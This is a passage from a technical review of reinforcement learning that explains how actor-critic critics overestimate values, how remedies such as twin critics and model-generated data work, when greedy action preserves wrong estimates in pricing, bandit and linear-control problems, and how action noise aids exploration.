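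The proof in "Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" does not give the size of the error, so the paper also measures it for DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d. It compares the critic's average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes, which start from states in the replay buffer and follow the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated the returns on both tasks.

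### How small errors accumulate

An error in the next state's value becomes part of the target for the current state, and then part of the targets for the states before it. Suppose that selecting overrated actions adds a bias b to the next value at every update. Starting from a correct critic, the first round of updates produces an error of γb, the second γb + γ²b, and so on. The error e stops growing when

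e = γ(b + e), which gives e = γb/(1 − γ)

For b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the critic's total overestimate is 9.9, or 99 times the bias each update adds. On the Control Suite, an agent that averages a reward of 0.5 per step has action values of around 50, so its critic would overestimate them by about 20%.

The critic's errors are uneven because its estimates are more accurate in some regions than in others. A uniform error of 9.9 would not harm the policy, because it would shift the value of every action in a state equally, as potential-based shaping does. With uneven errors, Fujimoto and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which an inaccurate critic overvalues a poor action and the next policy update reinforces that action.

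Thrun and Schwartz observed accumulated errors in a simulated robot that chose among five movements and received 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision. With one type of network, the estimates often exceeded their correct values by 10 or more, even though no correct value could be higher than 1. With the method that worked best, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. They also calculated that Q-learning with five actions would be expected to fail on a path of 60 steps unless the network's errors stayed below about 0.0094. This strict limit applies when the only reward comes at the end of the path, so that only discounting separates the value of one step from the next. A dense reward gives the critic more differences to learn from, so learning may succeed despite larger errors, but the factor γ/(1 − γ) is the same for any reward.

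In the TD3 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues separated the actor's effect on value estimates from that of bootstrapping. They trained critics on Hopper with target networks that changed at different speeds, including one setting equivalent to having no target networks. With a fixed policy, the estimates ended up similar at every speed, although they were more volatile without target networks. When the actor also learned from the critic, fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge.

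Generalisation can make accumulating overestimates grow without limit. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop in which overestimating an untried action raises the target for a stored action. Fitting that target also raises the values of similar actions. If the untried action is among them, the target rises again.

The error can grow even in a critic with a single weight, w. Suppose the critic gives the value w to a stored action and 2w to the untried action that the actor would take next. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. If w starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target for the stored action is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Fitting this target raises w to 1.98 and the untried action's value to 3.96, so the next target is 3.92. After ten rounds, w is about 926. If the buffer also contained the second action,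 with its true outcome of zero, training would pull 2w towards zero. With equal numbers of both actions and small learning steps, this pull would outweigh the growth, and w would shrink to zero.

### Taking the lower of two critics

The most common defence against overestimation is a second critic. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* introduced the idea of using one set of estimates to choose an action and another to evaluate it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action whose estimate is too high in the first set is no more likely than any other to have one that is too high in the second. The resulting estimate of the best action's value can even be too low.

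Fujimoto and colleagues tried this with two actors and two critics, and it reduced overestimation without eliminating it. Their critics were not independent, because they learned from the same buffer and from each other's estimates. TD3 therefore uses a single actor and the lower of the two estimates:

y = r + γ min(Q′₁(s′,a′), Q′₂(s′,a′))

If the critics estimate 40 and 43, the target uses the lower value, 40. Voelcker and colleagues state the assumption behind this rule. If each critic's error is independent noise around the true value, the minimum is too low on average. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the shortfall is 0.56σ. This bias accumulates, so with σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the critic would settle about 5.6 too low. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that several later experiments found this underestimation.

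Fujimoto and colleagues accepted the downward bias because the actor avoids underestimated actions, so errors in their values spread less through later updates. But the agent may also avoid good actions it has not tried, which can suppress exploration.

Taking the minimum of the two critics reduces overestimation less when their errors are similar. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the minimum lowers the estimate by only 0.18σ, and if the errors are identical, it doesn't lower the estimate at all. In the two-peak task, two critics trained on the actions −0.7 and −0.5 could both extend the same line and predict 1.9 at a = 0.6. The minimum would also be 1.9, and the critics' agreement would make an unreliable estimate look reliable.

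Still, the minimum made a large difference on three of the four tasks Fujimoto and colleagues used to test TD3's components. The scores below are average returns at the end of ten runs of a million steps each.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Two actors and two critics (Double Q-learning) | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

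Researchers are still trying to deal with the errors that critics share. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreement between two critics to measure uncertainty when comparing candidate next actions. Because disagreement cannot reveal a shared error, the method keeps the measured uncertainty above zero and uses a separate third critic to check the value of the chosen action. Added to SAC, TD3 and a later algorithm, TD7, the method achieved the highest average return on all four MuJoCo tasks tested. Higher returns do not establish that shared errors became smaller, and the third critic can correct an error only if it does not make the same one.

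### Many updates on little data

An agent can try to learn more from each step of experience by training its networks more often between steps. The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates per step. Raising it reuses data that are hard to collect, but also lets errors in the value estimates grow over more updates before new data arrive.

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) studied an extreme case by training a SAC agent on data from 1,000 random steps for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates, then letting normal learning resume. The task, from the Control Suite, was to spin an object with a robotic finger. The critic's values were reasonable at first but grew drastically during the initial updates. The longer this phase lasted, the longer most agents took to start learning afterwards. The values became wrong even for the stored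 state-action pairs, so this was not ordinary overfitting, in which a network fits its training data too closely and fails elsewhere.

Hussing and colleagues suspected that the growth began with overestimates of untried actions. To test this, they added a penalty that kept the actor's choices close to the stored actions, and the values still grew, but much less. The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also contributed. Adam, the standard choice, keeps running averages of both the gradients and their squares. Simple gradient descent with momentum, which averages only the gradients, almost eliminated the growth in one version of the experiment. RMSProp, which averages only the squares, made it worse. Their agents already used the minimum of two critics, which did not prevent the growth.

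The remedy they proposed limits the critic's internal features. The last layer of the critic multiplies a list of features φ(s,a) by a list of weights, and they first divided the features by their overall length:

Q(s,a) = w · φ(s,a)/‖φ(s,a)‖

The estimate can then never exceed the length of w, so the earlier layers cannot inflate it. With this change, the agent began to learn immediately, even after 100,000 initial updates. On the Control Suite's dog tasks, which simulate a complex animal, SAC did no better than a random policy, even with periodic network resets. With normalised features, it learned well using only one update per step, which suggests that runaway values had been a major obstacle there.

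Hussing and colleagues found that value estimates grew catastrophically much more often on tasks where the early rewards were small and uninformative. A dense reward can therefore help the critic as well as guide the policy, but it does not guarantee stability. On a task that rewards a simulated humanoid for running, using 32 updates per step sometimes made the value estimates diverge well after training began.

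### MAD-TD and the error at untried actions

Normalised features keep values from exploding, but they do not make extrapolations correct. Voelcker and colleagues analysed the remaining error mathematically and measured it.

Their analysis concerns a simplified critic, which multiplies fixed features by adjustable weights. Let Π be the target policy, Πᵢ each policy that contributed data, P the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and Dᵢ a diagonal matrix that records how often policy i visits each state-action pair. I is the identity matrix. Whether training is stable depends on the matrix on the left below, which they split into two parts:

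Σᵢ Dᵢ(I − γPΠ) = Σᵢ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σᵢ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π)

Training is guaranteed to be stable if the matrix on the left is positive definite, which means roughly that each update shrinks errors in the weights instead of enlarging them. The one-weight critic above does not meet this condition. Its stored action has feature 1 and its untried action has feature 2, so its matrix is the single number 1 × (1 − 0.99 × 2) = −0.98. Errors grow because this number is negative.

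The first sum on the right is always positive definite. It describes policies that learn from their own data. The actions in their targets also appear in that data, so training can correct their values. The second sum depends on the difference between the target policy and the policies that collected the data. It is zero when they are the same, and otherwise it can make the whole matrix unstable. Positive definiteness is sufficient for stability but not necessary, because well-chosen features may generalise correctly to untried actions. A deep network also changes its features as it learns, so the result explains how training can become unstable but does not prove that a particular agent will fail.

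To see how well a real critic generalises, Voelcker and colleagues trained TD3 to make the simulated dog walk. Their agent already had a regularised network and used the minimum of two critics. They kept about 5% of its transitions out of training and measured the critic's loss, its mismatch with the one-step target, on three sets of data:

- Training: transitions on which the critic had trained.
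- Validation: the transitions they had kept out of training, with the actions that the agent originally took.
- On-policy: the same states as in the validation set, but with the current policy's action. They reset the simulator to each state and ran that action to observe its real outcome.

The loss was higher on the validation data than on the training data, and highest on the on-policy data. The validation and on-policy data had the same states, so the gap between their losses was due to the change in actions. The critic was therefore least reliable for the actions used in its own targets. The loss also covers only one step, so it can understate the error in the value. In the earlier calculation, a bias of 0.1 per update made the values 9.9 too high.

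Voelcker and colleagues then compared 1, 8 and 16 updates per step. Overestimation grew with the number of updates. New data kept the values from diverging permanently, but the effects of severe early overestimation took a long time to disappear.

Voelcker and colleagues' remedy, MAD-TD, uses a learned model of the environment to generate data for untried actions. In each training batch, the agent replaces 5% of the transitions, about 26 of 512, with artificial ones. Each starts from a stored state s, takes the current policy's action π(s), and uses the reward and next state that the model predicts. The model can also be wrong, but the actor is not trained to find its errors the way it is trained to find high values. They also argue that a slightly wrong value is more useful than a diverging one, especially early in training, when there is little real data.

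With this small addition, the gap between the on-policy and validation losses closed at one update per step, and the early overestimation disappeared on all the dog and humanoid tasks. As the number of updates per step rose, returns on the dog tasks stagnated or fell without model data, but stayed the same or improved with it. The gains from more updates were limited except when the dog had to run. The full method, which also used the model to plan one step ahead when acting, performed about as well as or better than two strong existing algorithms on these tasks.

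Further tests suggest that the choice of artificial actions was crucial. When the model simulated random actions instead of the current policy's, performance dropped nearly to the level reached without model data. Adding more artificial data did not help significantly, and very large amounts made performance worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the model's mistakes. Smaller models also reduced performance, although even one with 64 hidden units per layer helped somewhat.

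Voelcker and colleagues also searched for the small changes to the actor's preferred action that most altered the critic's value estimate. On the humanoid tasks, the estimates changed more sharply for critics trained without model data, at least during part of training. Sharp local rises in the estimate can easily steer the actor toward actions that are no better.

MAD-TD starts its artificial transitions from states that earlier policies visited, so it does not correct values in states that only the new policy would reach. The agent must also be able to learn a sufficiently accurate model during training. On some simple tasks, MAD-TD did worse than one competing algorithm, which Voelcker and colleagues attribute to a network too large for those tasks.

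### Measuring values and rankings

*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) compares critics' value estimates directly with the returns that follow an action. The researchers trained agents on five Gym tasks, froze each policy, and trained new critics for it. They then ran 2,048 real rollouts from each of 256 stored state-action pairs to estimate the true values. Critics that learned from model-generated experience had smaller errors than critics that learned only from the replay buffer, particularly early in training. Unlike the one-step loss in the dog experiment, this comparison captures accumulated error. But it does not measure how well the critics valued untried actions, because the tested actions all came from the buffer.

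For choosing actions, the order of the value estimates matters more than their overall level. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) reports a small test of a critic's ranking on a building's ventilation system. The researchers considered using a TD3 critic to score candidate actions for a language model that they were training to control the system. Because their simulator was deterministic, one rollout per candidate gave the exact value of taking that action and then following the TD3 policy. The critic picked the best candidate in only five of ten states. Ten states are too few for a precise error rate, but the researchers decided to score the candidates with rollouts instead. The same critic had still been useful for training the TD3 policy, which depends more on the local slope of the critic's estimates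 than on a correct ranking of separate actions.

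## When does greedy action correct a wrong estimate, and when does it preserve it?

A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, soon tries an overrated action, sees the poor result and lowers its estimate. It avoids underrated actions, so it collects no direct data that would raise their estimates. Whether it corrects an underestimate depends on how much it can learn about the actions it avoids from the rewards of those it takes.

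### Overrated actions get tested

The two simple critics fitted to the two-peak reward show both cases. The linear critic's agent tries the overrated action 1 and receives far less than predicted, which gives it a data point that the line cannot fit. The quadratic critic's agent stays at −0.5 and never tries the higher peak. It receives exactly the predicted reward of 0.6, so nothing it observes contradicts the critic.

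Bad luck can have the same effect. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) recalls a classic example from the theory of bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown rewards. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, another does so with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. An agent tries each once and from then on picks the option with the higher average. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the better option gives 0 on its first trial and the worse one gives 1. Further trials correct the overestimate of the worse option by bringing its average down to about 0.5, but that is still above the better option's average of 0, so the agent never tries the better option again.

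Even overestimates can take a while to correct when an agent learns from a large replay buffer. With 64 transitions per batch and a million in the buffer, as in DDPG, 1,000 updates have only about a 6% chance of including a given new transition. The agent may therefore have to repeat an overrated action many times before its critic's estimate falls.

### Learning from another agent's actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup found that a DDPG agent learned badly from a buffer that another agent was filling, although the other agent learned well from the same buffer. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect in detail, mostly on Atari games, which have discrete actions. They modelled their "tandem" set-up on a 1963 psychology experiment with pairs of young animals. Both animals saw the same things, but only the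 one that controlled the pair's movements developed adequate vision.

In the tandem set-up, an active agent plays the game while a passive agent with the same network design trains on the same batches in the same order. The passive agent's choices never affect the data. Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

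Bootstrapping made the passive agents' errors larger but was not their main cause. When the researchers computed the passive agent's training targets entirely from the active agent's networks, its values no longer rose above the active agent's, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Small errors in how its values rank actions can cause this failure, even if none of the values is far too high.

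In a second version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, froze the original, and let the copy continue learning from games the original played. The copy started with the same weights, so the data initially came from its own policy. Yet its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. It fell just as badly when the copy learned to predict the returns that followed each action, without bootstrapping. The frozen agent mostly took the actions it preferred, so the data did little to constrain the copy's value estimates for the rest. When one of those estimates drifted too high, the copy came to prefer that action, but the frozen agent was still playing, so the bad result never entered the data.

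The gap narrowed substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. The passive agent also did relatively better when the active agent acted more randomly. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action whatever the agent chose, made no substantial difference. A larger buffer mostly delayed the failure, and more updates on the same data made it worse.

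These results are good evidence that an agent limits its overestimates by acting on its own estimates. They are weaker evidence about underestimates, because the active agents also took random actions under the ε-greedy rule.

### A price that confirms a false belief

Greedy action can preserve an error indefinitely, even when actions are continuous and every action earns a reward. Suppose the true daily demand for a product at price p is 10 − 2p units, but the seller believes it is 4 − 0.5p. The seller then predicts daily revenue of p(4 − 0.5p), which is highest at a price of 4, with predicted sales of 2 units. True demand at that price is also 2 units, so the seller earns 8 a day, as expected, although a price of 2.5 would sell 5 units and earn 12.5.

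| Price | Revenue the seller predicts | True revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| 3.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 3.9 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 4.5 | 7.9 | 4.5 |

The seller underrates all the better prices and so never tries them. Random daily variation in demand does not correct these estimates, because sales at a price of 4 still average 2.

The seller stays at a price of 4 because its estimate of how demand responds is wrong, even though a small cut to 3.9 would increase its reward. This differs from a local optimum, such as the lower peak of the two-peak reward, where any small change in action reduces reward.

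This belief is one of infinitely many like it. For any price c between 0 and 5, the belief that demand at price p is a − bp, with a = 20 − 4c and b = 10/c − 2, makes c look like the best price and correctly predicts sales there. Only the belief for c = 2.5 is true.

If demand did not vary from day to day, sales at two different prices would reveal the true demand line. With random variation, early sales can suggest the wrong slope. Greedy prices then cluster, so later sales provide little information about the slope. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, proved that when demand is a straight line plus normally distributed noise, a greedy seller's prices have a positive probability of never converging to the best one. Their proof uses a case in which the price stays at its upper limit from the third period on. They concede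 that this may be very improbable, and that a manager would respond by raising the limit. But their simulations suggest that prices can also settle at wrong values between the limits.

Economists call this outcome incomplete learning, and have studied it since *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) treated a seller's choice of price as a bandit problem. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts that Rothschild considered a finite set of prices and found that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand. McLennan (1984) extended the finding to continuous prices. Both assumed that the seller discounts future revenue, so an optimal seller can stop experimenting because another experiment would cost more now than its discounted benefits are worth. A greedy seller does not make this comparison, and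 may stop even when another experiment would be well worth its cost.

Harrison and colleagues give an example with only two possible demand curves. The chance that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of two-thirds estimates the chance of a sale as 1 − 0.5p, so the greedy price is 1. Both curves give a 0.5 chance of a sale at that price, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief, and the seller keeps charging 1. This loses about 8% of the achievable revenue if the first curve is true and 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues proved that two modified versions of the greedy policy keep the expected total loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

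### How much should the price vary?

Small price changes are enough to correct the wrong estimate. At a price of 3.9, the seller expects to sell 2.05 units but will sell 2.2 on average, so repeated sales at that price will show that the believed slope is wrong. Den Boer and Zwart use the greedy price unless it falls inside a "taboo interval", a slowly shrinking range around the average past price. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) gives a simple version of this rule. If the greedy price in period t is less than κt^(−1/4) from the average past price, where κ is a constant, the seller moves it to that distance. With κ = 1, the minimum distance is about 0.32 after 100 periods and 0.1 after 10,000.

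The fourth root comes from balancing two costs. In the example, revenue is 12.5 − 2(p − 2.5)², so a small deviation δ from the best price costs only 2δ². Suppose the seller's deviations shrink as t^(−α), with α between 0 and ½. Over T periods, their squares add up to roughly T^(1−2α), and their total cost grows at the same rate. The deviations also make the estimate of the slope more accurate. Its squared error in period t is about 1/t^(1−2α), and the resulting errors in price cost a total of about T^(2α). Larger deviations raise the first cost and lower the second. The total grows most slowly when 1 − 2α = 2α, so α = ¼ and each cost grows as √T.

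Once the seller is otherwise charging the right price, deviating from it by t^(−1/4) in each period t costs a total of about 400 over 10,000 periods, compared with 45,000 for a seller stuck at a price of 4.

Keskin and Zeevi proved that no pricing policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. They also proved that any greedy policy with modifications comes within a logarithmic factor of that rate if it meets two conditions:

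- The squared distances of past prices from their average add up to at least a constant times √t.
- The squared departures from the greedy price add up to at most a constant times √t.

A purely greedy policy can violate the first condition, and its regret can be proportional to T because it gets stuck at a suboptimal price. A policy that charges a test price on a fixed fraction of days violates the second condition, and can also have regret proportional to T because it never stops testing.

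*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) proves for a related problem that a learner can also improve its estimates without forced deviations, by adaptively limiting how much past data it uses. A likely reason is that estimates based on less data fluctuate more, which keeps the actions varied.

### When does greedy choice explore enough by itself?

A greedy seller can learn without deliberately varying the price if every sale provides the missing information. Suppose the seller knows that demand falls by 2 units for every unit of price but does not know the intercept. After selling 2 units at a price of 4, the seller can infer that the intercept is 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 and the best price is 2.5. Noise would make this inference less precise, but every price would be equally informative. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) gives this as the reason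 that sellers who know the effect of price don't need to explore prices.

Other prior knowledge lowers the achievable regret without making greedy choice safe. Keskin and Zeevi considered a seller who knows the average demand at one long-standing price but not the slope of the demand curve. As long as the best price differs from the long-standing one, charging prices near the best also reveals the slope, and the smallest achievable regret grows as log T instead of √T. But a greedy seller can still drift back to the long-standing price, where sales give no new information. In their simulation, regret grew in proportion to T under greedy pricing and logarithmically under the version with forced deviations.

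Slivkins and colleagues found a general condition that separates the two cases. They assume the agent knows a set of possible reward functions that contains the true one, and always takes the best action under the function that best fits its data. A "decoy" is another function in the set that correctly predicts the reward of its own best action, even though that action is not truly the best. In the pricing example, the belief 4 − 0.5p produces a decoy. So does the quadratic critic in the two-peak task, if the set includes both it and the true reward function.

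Slivkins and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of reward functions, the greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically if there is no decoy. If there is a decoy, an agent that starts by trying each action once has a positive probability of repeating the decoy's action forever. That probability may be very small, so an agent can succeed in most runs and still have average regret proportional to T.

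Decoys exist for almost all problems with linear or polynomial rewards, even though these structures let an agent generalise widely. Suppose each of two motors can turn forward (1) or backward (−1), and the true reward is 0.6 times the first setting plus 0.3 times the second. Running both forward earns the maximum reward, 0.9. An agent that believes the weights are 0.2 and −0.1 will run the first forward and the second backward. It expects 0.3 from this and receives 0.3, and it doesn't try running both forward because it expects only 0.1 from that.

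Variety in the situations an agent meets can remove decoys. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a randomly chosen situation before each choice. Slivkins and colleagues proved that there are no decoys if the reward is linear in known features and those features vary enough across situations for every action, because even a greedy agent then sees enough combinations of features to learn the weight of every feature. Very small variations are enough in principle, although learning may be slow. If the agent knows only that similar actions in similar situations earn similar rewards, this argument fails and decoys are again common.

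### Simple noise is enough for linear systems

The pricing seller faces the same decision every day. A robot's actions also change its next state, and linear-quadratic control is the simplest standard model of that problem. The state x and the action u are lists of real numbers, and the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where A and B are unknown matrices and w is a random disturbance. Each step has a cost that is quadratic in the state and action, so the agent gets informative feedback all the time. A natural approach is to estimate A and B from past data and then act as if the estimates were exact. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. It is the same greedy approach as the seller's, and it can fail for the same reason.

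Suppose the state and action are single numbers, the cost is 0.5x² + u², and the agent believes that A = B = 1. Under that belief, the best rule is u = −0.5x, and the agent expects the next state to be x − 0.5x = 0.5x, plus the disturbance. If the true values are A = 1.1 and B = 1.2, the next state is 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x, plus the disturbance. The agent's observations therefore match its belief, although the best rule for the true values is about u = −0.54x.

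Adding a random number η to the action lets the agent determine whether B is 1 or 1.2, because the next state becomes 0.5x + Bη + w and its correlation with η depends on B. The disturbance w keeps the state moving, which helps the agent learn the combined effect of the system and its own rule (here 0.5), but w alone does not let the agent separate A from B.

The regret from this noise depends on how sensitive performance is to errors in the model. Mania and colleagues proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that, when the model's error is small, the performance loss from acting on the estimated model grows with the square of that error. The calculation is then the same as for prices, and noise that shrinks as t^(−1/4) gives regret of order √T. If the loss were proportional to the error, the same calculation would give regret of order T^(2/3). Over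 a million steps, ignoring constants, that would mean a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that more sophisticated exploration cannot improve on this rate. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is

√(dᵤ² · dₓ · T)

where dᵤ and dₓ are the numbers of action and state dimensions, and certainty equivalence with simple added noise achieves it. The lower bound uses the ambiguity in the example. For an ordinary system, there are many nearby systems that behave identically under its optimal rule but have different optimal rules of their own. An agent must depart from the rule to tell them apart, and every departure costs something.

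Doubling the number of action dimensions only doubles this regret. Simchowitz and Foster stress that simple noise is much less effective in general problems with discrete states and actions, where the experience it requires can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### What if the agent knows only that similar actions earn similar rewards?

Linear models let an agent learn about distant actions from small changes. A much weaker assumption is that the reward is Lipschitz, which means that it cannot change faster than some known rate. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) states the condition as

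|μ(x) − μ(y)| ≤ L(x,y)

where μ is the average reward and L(x,y) is the distance between actions x and y, measured on a suitable scale. A trial of one action now reveals something about its neighbours but almost nothing about distant actions. The agent has to search the whole space, at least coarsely.

To see what that costs, divide the space into cells of width r. In d dimensions there are about (1/r)^d cells. Detecting that a cell is worse than the best by a gap of r takes about 1/r² noisy trials, each of which loses about r, so testing that cell costs about 1/r. Clearly worse cells cost no more, because fewer trials are enough to reject them. Testing all the cells therefore costs up to about (1/r)^(d+1). Even after choosing the right cell, the agent may lose up to about r per step because it does not know the best action inside it, or rT in total. The two costs are equal when r = T^(−1/(d+2)),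 and regret is then of order

T^((d+1)/(d+2))

With one action dimension, the total loss over T steps grows as T^(2/3). With the Minitaur's eight, it grows as T^0.9, so the average loss per step shrinks only as T^(−0.1), and halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much experience.

The number of cells shows the same problem. Dividing the range of each of eight joints into ten parts gives 10⁸ cells for a single state. At the Minitaur's rate of 160,000 steps in two hours, trying each cell once would take 52 days.

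This worst case assumes that good actions could be anywhere and that many regions are almost as good as the best. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) introduces a "zooming algorithm", which concentrates its trials where rewards look high. Its regret has the same form, with the zooming dimension in place of d. The zooming dimension measures how many cells it takes to cover the near-optimal actions. If the reward falls off from a single peak in proportion to distance, the zooming dimension is 0 and regret is of order √T. If the peak is rounded, so that the loss grows with the square of the distance, more actions are nearly optimal and the zooming dimension is d/2. With a rounded peak and eight joints, halving the average loss takes 64 times as much experience. The algorithm does not require the zooming dimension as an input.

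Gaussian-process bandits lie between linear and Lipschitz problems. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that specifies how closely the rewards of two actions are related at any distance. After a few trials, it gives every action an estimated reward and a standard deviation. Srinivas and colleagues, in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), analysed an agent that takes the action with the highest sum of its estimate and a multiple of its standard deviation. An untried action can thus be attractive because its value is uncertain. For very smooth rewards, their bound on regret grows roughly as

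√(T · (log T)^(d+1))

This is close to √T when T is large enough, but the logarithmic factor depends strongly on dimension. With d = 8 and T = 160,000, the expression is about 28 million, far more than the number of steps, so the bound guarantees nothing at the scale of the Minitaur experiment.

For less smooth rewards, dimension affects the exponent too. Researchers often describe smoothness by a number ν, which is higher for smoother functions. For a common family of such functions, *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017) shows that no algorithm can guarantee regret growing more slowly than T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). At ν = 1 this is the Lipschitz rate, and as ν increases it approaches √T.

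The table compares these rates, assuming eight action dimensions for those that depend on the number of dimensions. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, except where the regret itself is logarithmic.

| What the agent knows | Growth of regret | Experience needed to halve the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is linear, with one point known | log T | slightly over 2 times |
| Demand is linear | √T | 4 times |
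| The system is linear and the cost quadratic | √T | 4 times |
| Rewards have smoothness ν = 2.5 | T^0.81 (at best) | 37 times |
| Rewards are Lipschitz | T^0.90 | 1,024 times |

### What carries over to neural critics?

None of these guarantees applies directly to a deep actor-critic agent. They assume that the true function belongs to a known family and that the agent can find the function that best fits its data. A neural critic can represent a very wide range of functions, and its extrapolations depend partly on how the network was initialised and trained.

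Such a critic can still make the error in the pricing example. If a DDPG or TD3 agent always takes the actor's preferred action in a given state, its rewards there do not determine the slope that the actor follows, just as sales at a single price do not determine how demand responds to price. Adding a little noise to the action lets the agent compare nearby actions. The information this gives about the slope grows with the square of the noise's size, so with half the noise, the agent needs about four times as many trials for the same precision.

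A correct slope helped the seller so much because revenue had only one peak and demand was a straight line. A small price cut at 4 therefore also gave information about demand at 2.5. In the two-peak task, small variations around the lower peak reveal almost nothing about the higher one, and more data of the same kind would only make the agent more certain that it should stay there.

The Lipschitz rates are too pessimistic for many real tasks. The Minitaur learned to walk in 625 times fewer steps than there are cells in the coarse grid for a single state. It cannot have searched the possible actions systematically, so following local improvements must have been enough to reach a good gait. Its success does not show that it found the best gait, or that the same approach would work on a task where getting from a good policy to a better one requires passing through much worse ones.

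Variation in the states an agent visits may also partly replace deliberate exploration. A walking robot's posture differs slightly at every step, and its greedy action changes with it. If the critic generalises correctly, outcomes in one posture can correct its estimates in another. The result for linear contextual bandits shows that this variation can be enough to correct wrong estimates, but it depends on known, fixed features. A neural network learns its features, and may represent two postures as similar even though the same action has different effects in them.

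Bootstrapping can spread underestimates to other states, a problem that bandits don't have. Suppose a robot's critic underestimates the value of the movement that would let it recover from a lean. If the actor chooses a worse movement, the critic correctly gives the lean a low value under the current policy, and earlier actions that lead to it also get low values. The robot then avoids leaning and gets fewer chances to discover the recovery. Adding noise to its actions while it leans would help only if it still leaned often enough to try the right movement. Optimistic methods try to prevent this by raising the values of uncertain actions so that the agent tests them.

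## What does adding random noise to actions achieve?

Most continuous-control agents explore by adding a random number to each part of the actor's preferred action, so the critic also learns from the results of nearby actions. This exploration is undirected because the agent doesn't work out which actions are uncertain, and tries actions whether or not it is likely to learn anything from them. DDPG and TD3 have no other deliberate source of exploration. The designer of an agent that uses this method has to choose how large the noise is, how it varies over time, and whether it shrinks during training.

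### Gaussian, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck and pink noise

If each part of an action can range from −1 to 1, the agent executes

aₜ = clip(μ(sₜ) + εₜ)

where μ(sₜ) is the actor's choice, εₜ is the noise, and clipping keeps the result within the limits. Each action dimension has its own noise.

With Gaussian noise, the agent draws εₜ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, often 0.1. Each draw is independent of the previous ones, which makes the sequence white noise.

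Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) noise, which DDPG originally used, starts from the previous disturbance:

εₜ = εₜ₋₁ − θεₜ₋₁Δt + σ√Δt · ηₜ

Here ηₜ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, and the term with θ pulls the noise back towards zero. With θ = 0.15 and Δt = 0.01, the common settings used by Hollenstein and colleagues, each step keeps 99.85% of the previous disturbance. The same σ therefore produces different sizes of disturbance for the two kinds of noise. At σ = 0.5, OU noise that starts from zero has a typical size of 0.05 on the first step and takes about 100 steps to reach 0.47.

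Pink noise belongs to a family of "coloured" noises, which differ in how much of their variation is slow and how much is fast. The power of the noise at frequency f is

S(f) ∝ f^(−β)

White noise has β = 0 and equal power at all frequencies. Pink noise has β = 1, so doubling the frequency halves the power. Red noise, which OU noise closely resembles, has β = 2, so doubling the frequency divides the power by four. A program generates coloured noise by drawing random Fourier coefficients, multiplying each by f^(−β/2), transforming them into a sequence over time, and rescaling the result to a variance of 1. Each value then has the same normal distribution whatever the colour, and only the relation between successive values changes. An agent such as SAC can use these values to sample its actions instead of its usual independent draws.

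### Why correlation in time matters

Suppose each action moves a robot's hand by an amount equal to the action. A hundred independent perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.1 mostly cancel, typically shifting the hand by 0.1 × √100 = 1. A single perturbation of 0.1 held for 100 steps shifts it by 10. A hundred perturbations with the same standard deviation but a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps typically shift it by about 4.1.

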